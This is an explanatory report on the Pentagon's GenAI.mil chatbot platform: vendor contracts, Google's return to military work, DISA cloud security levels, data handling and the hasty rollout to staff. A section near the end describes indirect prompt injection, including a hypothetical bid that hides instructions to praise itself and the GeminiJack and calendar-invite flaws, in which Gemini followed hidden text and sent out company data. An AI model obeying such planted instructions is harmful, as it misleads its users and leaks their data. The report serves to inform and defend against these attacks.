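Critics in 2025 focused on xAI. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that xAI received its award after Musk had spent months cutting other companies' federal contracts, and days after its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler. Glenn Parham, who worked on the project's early stages at the Pentagon, told NBC News that planning dated back to the Biden administration and that nobody had held "a single discussion" with xAI before he left. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he said. But Parham left in March, four months before the award, so his account doesn't cover any later discussions.

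In September Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth about the award, which she considered "uniquely troubling", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*. She asked for the full scope of xAI's work, how its contract differed from the other three, and who would answer for any failures involving Grok, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from her office. She also worried about data, because Musk had seen sensitive contracting and personnel records while working for the government. Senator Warren's office (2025) found no sign that the contract limited what data he could collect or how he could use it.

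On paper, xAI received the same deal as the others. The July notice uses identical wording for all three companies and lists the same $200 million ceiling and initial sum for each, which counts against the idea that Musk's company got better financial terms. It doesn't show why the CDAO chose xAI, which was Warren's main question. The notice lists the recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, so readers have to compare it with the CDAO's announcement of the same day and work out by elimination that this is xAI.

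The Pentagon is not known to have replied publicly to Warren's letter. When the CDAO announced the awards, it defended them in general terms, saying they brought in "the best U.S.-based frontier AI talent" and showed that the department could buy at the speed of new technology. Speed is a fair reason to use a flexible form of agreement, but it doesn't justify withholding the scope of work afterward, at least for the unclassified parts.

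### Google's return to military work

Google's part in GenAI.mil would have seemed less likely seven years earlier. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, objecting to the company's work on Project Maven. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, and they asked for a policy that would keep Google out of it permanently. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the Maven contract. That June, Pichai published AI principles that listed things the company would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated international norms.

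Pichai gave the employees only part of what they had asked for. He wrote at the time that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and health care for veterans. The 2018 principles would probably have allowed a chatbot that helps a recruiting office with its paperwork.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited uses. Demis Hassabis, the head of its DeepMind laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead its development. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In the new principles Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer named any application it would refuse.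 Google signed its agreement with the CDAO five months later. Dropping the list made little difference to the office uses of GenAI.mil, but it removed an obstacle to the other half of that agreement, the prototypes for warfighting.

The largest known staff protest over the new work came in April 2026, a day before Google signed an extension of its Pentagon agreement to classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse the extension, according to the newsletter Memorandum. They argued that AI systems make mistakes and concentrate power, and that Google would have no way to see how the military used its models on classified networks.

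Google's management answered that the work was responsible and mostly routine. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said Google helped government agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and vehicle fleet maintenance. The company also said it still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". In Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was "proud" to be one of many supporting national security.

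Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, thought those assurances were empty. He wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The terms that the Washington Examiner quoted support his first point, because they deny Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google's stated limits therefore depend on the Pentagon's cooperation. A defender of the deal could accept this and argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army operates.

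Google's management gave way to employee protest in 2018 but not in 2026. One reason may be that fewer employees signed in 2026, even though the workforce had roughly doubled. The number of signatures is an imperfect measure of opinion, though, because signing looked riskier after Google fired dozens of employees in 2024 following protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google's rivals also had contracts with the Pentagon by then, so a refusal was more likely to give them the business than to set an example for the industry.

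The 2026 letter was about classified work, and its argument about secrecy applies less strongly to a website for unclassified documents, but the purchasing arrangements connect the two. If eWeek is right that Google's classified work came as an amendment to the $200 million agreement, the Pentagon went from office software to secret networks without having to hold a new competition. In that case, employees who had no objection in December to helping the military write memos learned by April that the same contract could also cover classified work.

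## Clearing Gemini for sensitive data

Besides signing an agreement with Google, Pentagon officials had to decide that the company's computers were safe enough to hold sensitive documents before anyone there could paste one into Gemini. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, sets the rules for such decisions in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The process starts from a civilian program, adds military requirements, and ends when an official accepts the remaining risk.

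The civilian program is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. It lets the government assess a cloud service once and share the results among agencies. An accredited outside company checks the service against a list of security controls, including who can enter a data center, how the provider screens its employees and what the system logs. The list is longer for services where a breach would do more harm. Google's cloud services, including its AI products, come under the strictest level, FedRAMP High, according to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*.

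FedRAMP High is the top civilian standard for unclassified data, but the Pentagon doesn't accept it on its own for CUI. It sorts data into four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Level | Data | Starting point for the assessment | Who else can use the same cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data that is not CUI | FedRAMP Moderate or High, with no further tests | Anyone |
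| 4 | CUI | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus military controls | US governments at all levels, their contractors and sometimes other companies |
| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus more military controls | Federal agencies |
| 6 | Classified data up to secret | FedRAMP High, plus controls for classified data | Federal agencies, on a closed network |

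Levels 4 and 5 overlap. DISA describes the harm from a leak at either level as a "serious adverse effect" on operations, property or people. CUI belongs at Level 5 if its owner or a law requires extra protection. Level 5 is also the minimum for national security systems, which serve purposes such as intelligence or the command of troops, and some of which hold only unclassified data. Because the department cleared GenAI.mil at Level 5, its staff did not have to work out which kind of CUI they were handling.

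Level 5 doesn't cover every unclassified document. NIPRGPT ran at Level 5 too, but the Department of the Air Force barred personal information, health records and export-controlled data from it. So what people may type into GenAI.mil depends on the platform's own rules as well as its impact level.

### What Level 5 adds to Level 4

The biggest difference is separation from other customers. To save money, cloud companies run many customers' work on the same machines and use software to keep it apart. DISA accepts this at Level 4 if the software barriers are strong, but at Level 5 it requires "physical separation" from everyone outside the federal government. It worries that a software flaw could let one customer into another's data, and that police who seize a private customer's files could also take military files stored on the same equipment.

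Google's design seems to conflict with that requirement. Google meets Level 5 through Assured Workloads, which "does not rely on physical infrastructure distinct from its public cloud data centers", according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. Software restricts where the data goes and who can reach it. DISA's guide leaves room for this, because DISA does not object to sharing a building below Level 6, allows for logical separation in another passage, and lets providers propose equivalents to its requirements. DISA also said it was reviewing the Level 5 separation rules. When Google won its authorization in 2022, a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *DISA approves Google to host more sensitive DOD cloud data* described a "rigorous assessment of physical, logical, and cryptographic isolation controls".

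DISA was evidently satisfied, but the public documents don't show why. Google argues that its approach is cheaper and more flexible than building a separate government cloud. But it also makes the Pentagon depend more heavily on Google's isolation software, because separate machines would still offer some protection if that software failed.

The rules on staff are also stricter at Level 5. A Google employee with access to customer data needs a Tier 2 federal background investigation at Level 4 but normally a Tier 4 at Level 5, on a scale of 1 to 5. Administrators at Level 5 must log in with a physical security token, which DISA only recommends at Level 4. At both levels, DISA bars foreign nationals, except permanent US residents, from working on systems that hold CUI.

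The two levels have nearly the same location rules. Both require data to stay under US jurisdiction, normally in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or US territories. Google says Assured Workloads enforces this by default.

### Two signatures

A cloud service needs two approvals. DISA grants a provisional authorization, which means the service is secure enough to hold military data at a given level. An official at the organization that wants to use the service then grants an authority to operate, accepting the risk to the organization's data.

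For Level 5, some part of the Pentagon first has to sponsor the service. The outside assessor tests the extra military controls, DISA's staff check the report and summarize the risk, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to approve the service. The reviewers also ask whether people can log in with their access cards, whether the service would keep working if the department cut itself off from the internet during an attack, and whether an intruder could use the provider's internet connection as a back door into NIPRNet. After approval, the provider has to report significant changes and have them assessed, and DISA can withdraw its authorization.

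DISA (2022) announced Google's Level 5 authorization in December 2022, a year before Google introduced Gemini. Because DISA authorizes particular services and not whole companies, Google's later AI products needed their own clearance. Google now lists Gemini Enterprise, the business product on which Gemini for Government is built, among the services its authorization covers. (ChatGPT and Grok also needed clearance at Level 5, as the Department of War noted when it added ChatGPT.)

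An authorized product can still contain features that DISA hasn't approved. In September 2026, Google Cloud told customers that web grounding (answers based on web search results) had Level 4 authorization. The deep research agent, the tool for building agents and the image generator were still waiting for DISA's review. A month earlier, Google Cloud had listed those three features only as "submitted".

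This is puzzling, because GenAI.mil was offering deep research at the higher Level 5 by early 2026. Google's table stops at Level 4, so the Pentagon may have made a separate decision about its own version, or one of its officials may have accepted the risk before DISA finished. Neither Google nor the Pentagon is known to have explained it. Google also lists some unauthorized features that customers can't switch off, and recommends training employees not to use them. If any of those features are on GenAI.mil, training would be a weak safeguard for a site open to three million people.

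The department could cover everyone with one authority to operate, which DISA allows for services that it and the Pentagon's chief information officer designate for use across the department. When the War Department announced the clearance at the launch, it did not name the official who had accepted the risk or mention any conditions. Outsiders can't check the details because Google isn't allowed to share the authorization file. Google tells government agencies that want to see it to ask DISA.

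### The Army's block on NIPRGPT

The second signature explains how the Army could reject NIPRGPT after the Air Force had approved it. Under DISA's rules, an authority to operate from one service's official is valid only within that service, unless DISA signs a wider authorization. The Air Force described NIPRGPT's authority to operate in detail, including independent assessments and tests by a certified team of friendly hackers, but did not mention a provisional authorization from DISA. The tool still spread well beyond the Air Force, which suggests that other organizations were willing to rely on the Air Force's approval, though the Army had no duty to do so.

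The Army cited "cybersecurity and data governance" (Waterman, 2025, *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*) and does not seem to have been reacting to a breach. Gabriel Chiulli, the chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, said the service was moving from experiments to everyday use and wanted "guardrails in place" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*). Garciga told Breaking Defense (2025) that NIPRGPT was not the only tool affected. He was concerned about the rules on records and freedom of information as well as hacking, and he wanted AI tools with the necessary functions built in.

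The Army also had a reason to steer its staff to another tool, since it opened its own Workspace in May 2025, a month after the block. A skeptic could see the block as a way to remove competition for Workspace, although the concerns about records were real and applied to any tool soldiers used.

A department-wide approval makes this kind of dispute less likely, which is one of the better arguments for GenAI.mil. But a service could accept that Google's cloud meets Level 5 and still decide to keep certain records off it.

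### Google's promise and the users' questions

At the launch, Google Cloud said the platform would let the department apply Level 5 "data sovereignty controls", which limit where its data is stored and who can access it. Google Cloud also said the department's data on GenAI.mil "is never used to train Google's public models".

The second commitment addresses the most common fear about chatbots, that something one person types will turn up in another person's answer. But it refers only to public models. Service members told DefenseScoop that they wanted to know where their questions went, who could see them and whether their data would feed the commercial models on the site. Some also wanted clear guidance on storage and logging. Neither the Pentagon office in charge of GenAI.mil nor Google answered the publication's detailed questions. DISA's guide and Google's standard terms for business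 customers contain parts of the answers, though the Pentagon's contract may have different terms.

Google's launch promise leaves open whether prompts could be used to improve a version of Gemini made for the government. Under its standard terms, though, Google won't use a customer's data to train or fine-tune any model without the customer's permission or instruction, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. DISA also forbids providers to use military data for anything their contract doesn't specify. Google would therefore need the Pentagon's agreement, and the Pentagon hasn't said publicly whether it has agreed. In the spring of 2026, Google Cloud still listed its service for tuning Gemini models as under DISA review, which is some evidence that the Pentagon hadn't agreed by then.

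Activity on GenAI.mil is logged, because DISA requires cloud providers to keep audit records. The provider normally owns its logs of customers' access and use, and the contract determines how much of this the Pentagon receives. It isn't public whether GenAI.mil's logs include the full text of prompts or only facts such as who logged in and when.

DISA's staffing rules limit which Google employees could gain access to prompts, but don't identify those who have it. Under Google's standard 2025 terms, employees could examine prompts that its automatic filters had flagged as possible abuse. Google Cloud exempted customers who pay by invoice, probably including the Pentagon, from this review.

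Users may have more reason to think about who in the government can read their chats. The Air Force told NIPRGPT users that their sessions were not private and that the government could inspect them for several purposes, including misconduct investigations. Pentagon computers show the same standard warning at login, so people on GenAI.mil should expect similar monitoring. There is no comparable public document on whether a supervisor can ask to see their chats.

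In late 2025, Google Cloud stored customers' inputs for up to 24 hours by default to speed up later answers, though customers could turn this off. Flagged prompts could remain for up to 30 days, according to Google Cloud. Neither limit applies to saved chats. GenAI.mil lets users return to earlier conversations, so some system must keep them, but the Pentagon hasn't published a time limit.

When NIPRGPT closed, users had to save anything important themselves because the Air Force provided no export tool, and its memo did not make clear what would happen to the data left behind, DefenseScoop reported. By contrast, DISA's rules would require Google to return the Pentagon's data in a standard format on request if the Pentagon left the service, and then to delete Google's own copies or make them unreadable.

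Only one of the four questions, the one about logging, has a firm public answer, and that answer is incomplete. The answers to the others depend on contract terms and settings that the Pentagon could summarize on a single page without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The Air Force summarized similar information for NIPRGPT in four pages. Promises about data can also change. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* lists changes to a provider's terms of service as one of the usual risks of storing information with that provider.

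### What the clearance doesn't cover

Security officials assess confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity here means only that nobody has improperly changed the data. If Gemini invented a regulation, the system could encrypt it, store it and deliver it unaltered to the right officer without breaching any Level 5 requirement. In its NIPRGPT document, the Air Force described the tool's security approval and separately warned that the tool could give false answers.

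The clearance also doesn't establish that a person has a need to know. A supply clerk and an investigator may both have GenAI.mil accounts, but only the investigator should see the witness statements in a harassment case. If a colleague sends the clerk those statements, he can upload them to an authorized system even though he shouldn't be reading them.

Another problem is "classification by compilation", in which facts that are harmless separately become classified when someone combines them. The Air Force warned NIPRGPT users about this. For example, a table of every unit's training dates may reveal a planned deployment, even if each unit's dates are unclassified. A tool that can summarize twenty files in a minute makes this mistake easier to make. The mistake would put classified data on an unclassified network, which DISA calls a data spill.

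Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such mistakes are hard to undo. "Once it's in, it's part of the system," he said. DISA is a little more optimistic about stored files. It favors deleting the encryption key, which makes a file unreadable even if nobody can find every disk that holds it. It also requires providers of ready-made products to give customers tools for removing spilled data. But the cleanup also has to reach backups and any unencrypted copies, and it can't start until someone notices the mistake.

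Level 5 also does not guarantee that the model will follow only its user's instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the text of any document or web page as a single stream of words. If the document contains a sentence written as a command, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a company bidding for a contract could hide a line in its proposal telling any AI system to praise the bid. A contracting officer who asked for a summary might then get a glowing one without knowing why. This could happen without any data leaving the network or anyone breaking into a system.

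Researchers have found serious weaknesses of this kind in Google's business products. Noma Security, an AI security company, discovered one, which it named GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could hide instructions in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and the victim didn't have to open it. When an employee later asked Gemini about a related subject, Gemini could find the hidden instructions, follow them and send company information to the attacker.

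Noma reported the problem to Google in June 2025, and the two worked together to resolve it by November, according to SC Media. Google changed how the product worked but did not disclose the technical details. Noma published its findings on 8 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, and GenAI.mil opened the next day. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that another security company, Miggo, had found a similar weakness in how Gemini handled calendar invitations. Google confirmed this weakness too and took steps to block it.

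Google says its defenses against indirect prompt injection include training Gemini on examples of such attacks, filtering suspicious text and asking users to confirm certain actions. It doesn't claim to have eliminated the risk. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

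GenAI.mil was probably less exposed to GeminiJack than a typical company. The attack relied on Gemini's standing access to email, documents and calendars, and Schaeffer found in the spring of 2026 that GenAI.mil's agents had no such access. A hidden instruction would have to arrive in an uploaded file or on a web page that Gemini consulted. It could still distort an answer, but it could reach far less information.

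That protection comes partly from Gemini's inability to search email and shared files, which users want it to do. In September 2026 Google was still waiting for Level 5 authorization of the connectors that would allow this. Approval would make the site more useful, but attackers could then steal more data through hidden instructions. Google sells a filter against such attacks, Model Armor, but DISA was still reviewing it for Level 4. Google tells Level 4 customers to turn the filter off until DISA approves it.

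## Launching it to the whole workforce

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil 54 days after a mid-October 2025 order to launch it, according to Marcuse's article for CNAS. ChatGPT didn't join the site until the end of August 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Google had a head start because DISA had authorized its cloud three years earlier. Several officials told DefenseScoop they had known for months that the platform was coming but hadn't expected it to arrive the way it did. Some suggested that the people whose job was to help staff use AI were "beyond upset".

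### The pop-up, the memo and the posters

Many employees first heard of the site from a pop-up on their office computers. It showed a GenAI.mil logo, a quotation about how "victory belongs to those who embrace real innovation", a link, and the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Other employees suspected a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez, who writes for the Pentagon's news service. In such a test, an organization sends its staff a fake message and counts how many click the link. The pop-up looked much like one, so it was sensible to distrust it.

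DefenseScoop reports that the pop-up appeared on 9 December, the day of the launch, but Lopez put it a day earlier in the original version of his article. If he was right, employees had the link before anyone in authority had vouched for it. An email from each unit's computer support office the week before would have prevented the confusion with little effort.

Hegseth endorsed the site on 9 December with a video and a memo to all personnel. He wrote that he expected "every member of the Department to log in, learn it" and make it part of their work immediately. He wanted them to use AI every day as part of their "battle rhythm", the military term for a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings and reports. In the memo, which Arroyo reproduced with her article, he explained how to log in and said that Gemini was authorized for CUI. He didn't mention training, tell readers to check the answers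 or say what they must not upload.

The same week, posters went up around the Pentagon showing Hegseth pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam in the old Army recruiting posters. A photo caption in the Department of War's *This Week in DOW* (2025) describes employees as "highly encouraged" to use the tool, which is softer than "I expect". Staff disagreed about how firm the instruction was. A senior Army official considered it a department-level mandate, unlike earlier AI tools, which had felt optional. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said he didn't feel forced. Hegseth set no deadline and named no penalty, so commanders had to decide for themselves how seriously to take the instruction.

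Michael made the most specific promise when he said at the launch that three million people would have AI on their desktops "by the end of this week", adding "every single one", as DefenseScoop reported. GenAI.mil is a website, so the department could largely keep the promise by switching it on, without installing software on every computer. It hasn't published evidence that everyone could reach the site by that Friday. Col. Dave Butler, an Army spokesman, said on 28 January that the whole Army now had access, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). He may have meant that some soldiers had waited seven weeks for access, or only that everyone in the Army had it by then.

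Some people also had no suitable desktop. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), its order adopting the site, authorizes use only on government-furnished equipment. The order therefore excludes contractors who work on company laptops, although Michael had counted contractors among the three million.

### What the first users said

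Most of what the public knows about the workforce's first reactions comes from one DefenseScoop article, based on interviews with service members, officials and people in industry a little over a week after the launch. Most asked for anonymity because they weren't authorized to talk and feared retaliation. The article describes only about half a dozen service members and officials individually, out of three million, and people willing to risk retaliation may have stronger opinions than their colleagues.

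Later accounts add little to this evidence. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* both retell the hacking story from the same interviews. Lopez's article is separate evidence that the pop-up made people suspicious, but it doesn't show what they thought once they had logged in.

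A senior Army official called Gemini "one of the better, if not the best, model we've received so far" and said its answers read more like natural language than those of some other models. This praise for its prose doesn't establish that its answers were more accurate.

An infantry corporal gave the most useful account because he explained his method. He had used only commercial chatbots before. On GenAI.mil he wrote standard operating procedures, the written instructions a unit follows for routine tasks. He drafted an outline, told the model what to include and what he wanted to achieve, and got back points he hadn't considered. His superiors praised the results. He also warned that everything needed proofreading, which he could do well because he knew the work the procedures described. He compared older leaders' caution to that of teachers who forbid students to cite Wikipedia. But he didn't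 want officers to let AI make decisions for them, because in wartime their judgment would help get him home.

A reservist who used Gemini to help write 60-day training plans found the results acceptable but generic. The plans lacked doctrinal terms, the standard vocabulary that lets people in different units read a plan the same way. Uploading the relevant manual might have helped, but a new user without training might not think to do that. He still expected the site to save him time eventually.

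The Air Force leader who decided not to use the tool complained that the department had "shoved" it "into our face" without addressing anyone's concerns. He said he would not use it until someone told him which tasks it was for and what its limits were.

The complaint that GenAI.mil was weaker than NIPRGPT comes from a single defense official, who said "people are furious" about it. The official also thought Ask Sage and CamoGPT offered more security and more applications. The Marine Corps' published feature lists only partly support the complaint about NIPRGPT. The Corps' January 2026 list for GenAI.mil includes the main features it had listed for NIPRGPT in 2024, except preset prompts, and adds web search and deep research.

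But those lists leave out two possible advantages of the older tool. NIPRGPT used models from several companies, including Google and Anthropic, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, while GenAI.mil launched with only Gemini. The older military tools also let groups share document collections they had built. A unit that had spent a year building one could reasonably have seen starting again without it as a step backward.

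Many others had no earlier military tool to compare it with. DefenseScoop heard of troops in line units who were trying AI at work for the first time or had previously used public chatbots. They used GenAI.mil to write award packages, emails, performance reviews and orders. Some sources said more people knew about GenAI.mil than about the older tools because the department had advertised it so heavily. The advertising that annoyed the Air Force leader therefore seems to have reached some of the people most likely to put official material into a public chatbot.

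According to Futurism, someone posted a screenshot on Reddit that apparently showed an early user asking GenAI.mil about a commander who orders a second missile strike to kill two survivors of an attack on a suspected drug boat. Hegseth was facing questions about a real strike at the time. The chatbot reportedly answered that the order was "unambiguously illegal". Nobody has confirmed that the screenshot is genuine. Staff were always likely to ask an official chatbot legal questions, but Hegseth's memo included no advice about relying on the answers.

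### Three weeks to leave NIPRGPT

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026. After GenAI.mil opened, it brought the date forward to 31 December 2025, which gave users about three weeks to move. In a memo that DefenseScoop obtained, the department's data and AI office tied the date to the end of the current contract and told users to switch to GenAI.mil or another approved system.

Saved chats and workspaces would become unavailable, and uploaded files wouldn't transfer automatically. The office said finished memos and slides should already be in official storage, and told anyone with important material only in NIPRGPT to "export or reconstitute it" before the deadline. There was no export tool, so this probably meant copying chats by hand over the Christmas holidays. A unit with a workspace full of regulations and well-tested prompts had to rebuild it, though someone who used the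 chatbot for an occasional email lost almost nothing.

The Air Force could have run both systems for a few months, but it would have had to extend the contract and keep two tools secure. It had always described NIPRGPT as a bridge to commercial products, so closing it was no surprise, but the schedule was tight. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that lessons from NIPRGPT had been "foundational" in shaping the Pentagon's requirements and guardrails for generative AI. Even if so, the first users of GenAI.mil had received little practical guidance based on those lessons, though the lessons may have influenced the technical settings.

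News of the closing spread slowly. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 498/25* (2025), a message to all personnel on 17 December, listed NIPRGPT among the service's approved tools two weeks before the shutdown. On 21 January the U.S. Marine Corps still described it as "in the process of sunsetting". Clark, the Corps' AI lead, told DefenseScoop that the Corps would help users with high-priority transfers "on an as-needed basis", which suggests at least some of the data still existed three weeks after the deadline.

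On 26 June 2026, the Pentagon moved another older tool, the policy search application GAMECHANGER, onto GenAI.mil. The CDAO (2026) announced the move publicly three days earlier, though regular users may have heard sooner.

### Five services out of six

The Marine Corps formally adopted GenAI.mil on 21 January 2026. The Air Force and Space Force followed the next week, when Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced it on X, as Perez reported for MeriTalk. The Army also endorsed it on social media that week. On 2 February a Navy spokesperson called it the "mandated platform" for the whole Department of the Navy, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. A Pentagon official confirmed that every service except the Coast Guard had adopted it and more than a million people had used it.

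Staff had been able to log in since December, so adoption didn't give anyone new access. Leaders used it to tell staff which tool they preferred, but adoption meant different things in different services. The Air Force closed its own chatbot. The Marine Corps required commands to get headquarters' approval before building or buying other generative AI tools, but Marines could still use CamoGPT.

Adoption changed the least in the Army. Thousands of people reportedly used CamoGPT each day to get answers based on Army doctrine and training materials, and it could handle some classified information. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Army also wanted to use it to test agents before giving them to ordinary users. Butler said that lessons from the older tools were helping to improve GenAI.mil. These are good reasons to keep a research system, but the Army now had three tools, which was awkward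 for Garciga, who had argued for fewer.

The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), not the Pentagon, but it works on Pentagon networks and gave all its personnel access to GenAI.mil in December. It chose not to make the site its main AI tool, and is developing a prototype of its own called Ask Hamilton. Cmdr. Jonathan White, who leads its cloud, data and AI branch, wanted something "very Coast Guard-specific" and "not a generic chatbot", according to DefenseScoop's *Coast Guard hustling to refine and scale genAI ‘Ask Hamilton’ prototype* (2026). The service has 11 legal missions, from search and rescue to port security. White imagined inspectors aboard ships using Ask Hamilton to look up the relevant law instead of carrying it with them, and engineers using AI to check ship drawings against official requirements. GenAI.mil would meet demand in the meantime. He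 hoped Ask Hamilton would eventually appear inside the software people already used, so they wouldn't have to choose between models.

White expected to finish the prototype in 2026, but in July the *AI tools update* (2026) on MyCG, the service's internal news site, still listed it as "coming soon". Members already had GenAI.mil, a DHS chatbot called DHSChat, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and needed to know which to use for what. The update gave conflicting advice. It called DHSChat the "mandatory" choice for sensitive data, but a few paragraphs later recommended any of the three for "sensitive or law enforcement data".

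### Everyone at once or in stages

The Pentagon could have released GenAI.mil in stages, starting with a few thousand people in different kinds of offices, training them and fixing problems before letting in more. The Army had begun with 400 accounts when it tried Ask Sage, and Task Force Lima had recommended pilots before any department-wide release. In a staged release, early mistakes affect fewer people, and officials can compare offices that have the tool with offices still waiting for it. If a personnel office with Gemini clears its backlog faster than a similar office without it, that is some evidence that the tool saves time. The Pentagon lost the chance to make that comparison by giving everyone access in the same week.

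A staged release also has a drawback, because people who are waiting may keep using public chatbots. Michael defended the launch with the point he made at the Hudson Institute, that staff already used AI in private and lacked it only at work. DefenseScoop quoted him as saying that before GenAI.mil they hadn't known where to find AI or what the rules were, "so we just blew through that". White gave some support to this view in January, when he said he had seen authorized tools replace unauthorized ones very quickly. This was only his impression, but he was building an alternative to the Pentagon's product and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

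Burke disputed the idea that familiarity is enough. In Small Wars Journal, he called language models "deceptively simple" and argued that someone who pastes a homework question into ChatGPT and copies out the answer hasn't learned to use it well. In his experience, a chatbot can produce a 70% finished document in seconds, but making good work excellent takes much more effort, and users need to know the subject to catch false statements. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI to the military, told DefenseScoop that even on a military site, people paste in more than they need to, such as planning details and internal emails, because they want a better answer. His company stands to gain from doubts about general-purpose chatbots, but the habit he described is common.

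Michael himself told the Hudson Institute audience that there was still a waiting list for training six months after the launch. So staff had needed training as well as access, and many of them knew it.

Most of these critics wanted the tool to come with guidance and did not ask the Pentagon to postpone the launch. Burke dreaded more compulsory training and suggested optional courses instead, perhaps with promotion points for junior enlisted members who completed them.

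When the Coast Guard announced GenAI.mil to its whole workforce on 17 December, it required everyone to read its rules for generative AI and complete two courses as a condition of access, as DHS demanded. The announcement came only eight days after the Pentagon's launch, so such a condition doesn't have to cause a long delay. The courses covered privacy and cybersecurity but not the ways language models go wrong. The Coast Guard isn't known to have published anything on whether its members made fewer mistakes as a result.

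Giving everyone access at once was defensible, since many people had probably been using public chatbots, but telling them all to build GenAI.mil into their work immediately was harder to justify. A clerk who is unsure about a new tool can leave it alone until she has learned more, but not if her supervisor has read Hegseth's memo and expects her to use it every day.

### Signs of a rushed launch

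Outsiders rarely see the plans for a project like this, but they can look for signs of haste in public documents and in what employees report:

- Employees learn about the tool from the tool itself. If the first notice is a pop-up, and people have to wait for the secretary of defense to confirm that it is real, nobody has prepared local managers and support staff.
- Training exists, but users don't know about it. The department promised "no-cost training" in its launch release, as SOAA noted, and Lopez ended his article with a link to an online course. A week later, DefenseScoop's sources said they had received no formal training. Both accounts can be true if the department put material on the website and told hardly anyone.
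- Support is thin. In January the U.S. Marine Corps told users to follow a "tiered approach", sending technical problems to the main help desk and general questions to a CDAO mailbox. It gave the same email address for both.
- The old tool closes before its users have had a fair chance to move their work.
- The rules change soon after people start work. In January the Marine Corps barred all personally identifiable information from GenAI.mil, but it later allowed 36 categories of it, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a reference site for Marines.

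The changed rule is the weakest of these signs, because officials may start with a strict ban and relax it as they gain confidence. The shared email address is harder to excuse, since anyone who tested the instructions before sending them to the Marine Corps would have noticed it.

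## Setting the rules and training the users

In its January 2026 order, the Marine Corps allowed GenAI.mil users to enter CUI but forbade classified information, personally identifiable information (such as names or Social Security numbers) and protected health information (such as medical records). It warned that the tool may give "inaccurate, biased, or incomplete information" and told users to check every answer before using it officially. Lopez described a green banner and a reminder to double-check answers on the site, so people who never read the order can still see its main points.

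The site also has terms of use and a page of common questions, but only people with an access card can open them. A reservist told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that users had to find the explanations for themselves. The Pentagon isn't known to have published the terms, so outsiders have to piece the rules together from the services' orders and press reports.

### The ban on personal data

In the first week, DefenseScoop's sources had received almost no guidance except a ban on uploading personal data. Read literally, the ban stopped a Marine from pasting in a typical work email for a summary, because such emails end with the sender's name, rank, job title and telephone number, all of which are personal data.

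By late November 2026 the limits were much looser. According to the Semper Admin Portal, the 36 permitted categories include those everyday details as well as Social Security numbers, passport information, biometrics, religious preference and law enforcement information. Under the site's guidance, Marines should submit only the personal data a task needs, and uploading health records or classified information can lead to disciplinary action.

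The portal's editors received the new authorization from a subject-matter expert on 29 November, so the change may be older. The authorization isn't public, and a Marine whose superior questions an upload would want to see it rather than rely on a reference site's summary.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*, which dates from before NIPRGPT closed, already allowed members to enter personal data into another government chatbot, DHSChat, but not into NIPRGPT or CamoGPT. The ban was therefore a decision about particular systems, and officials could change it without waiting for a better model.

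### How the services' orders differ

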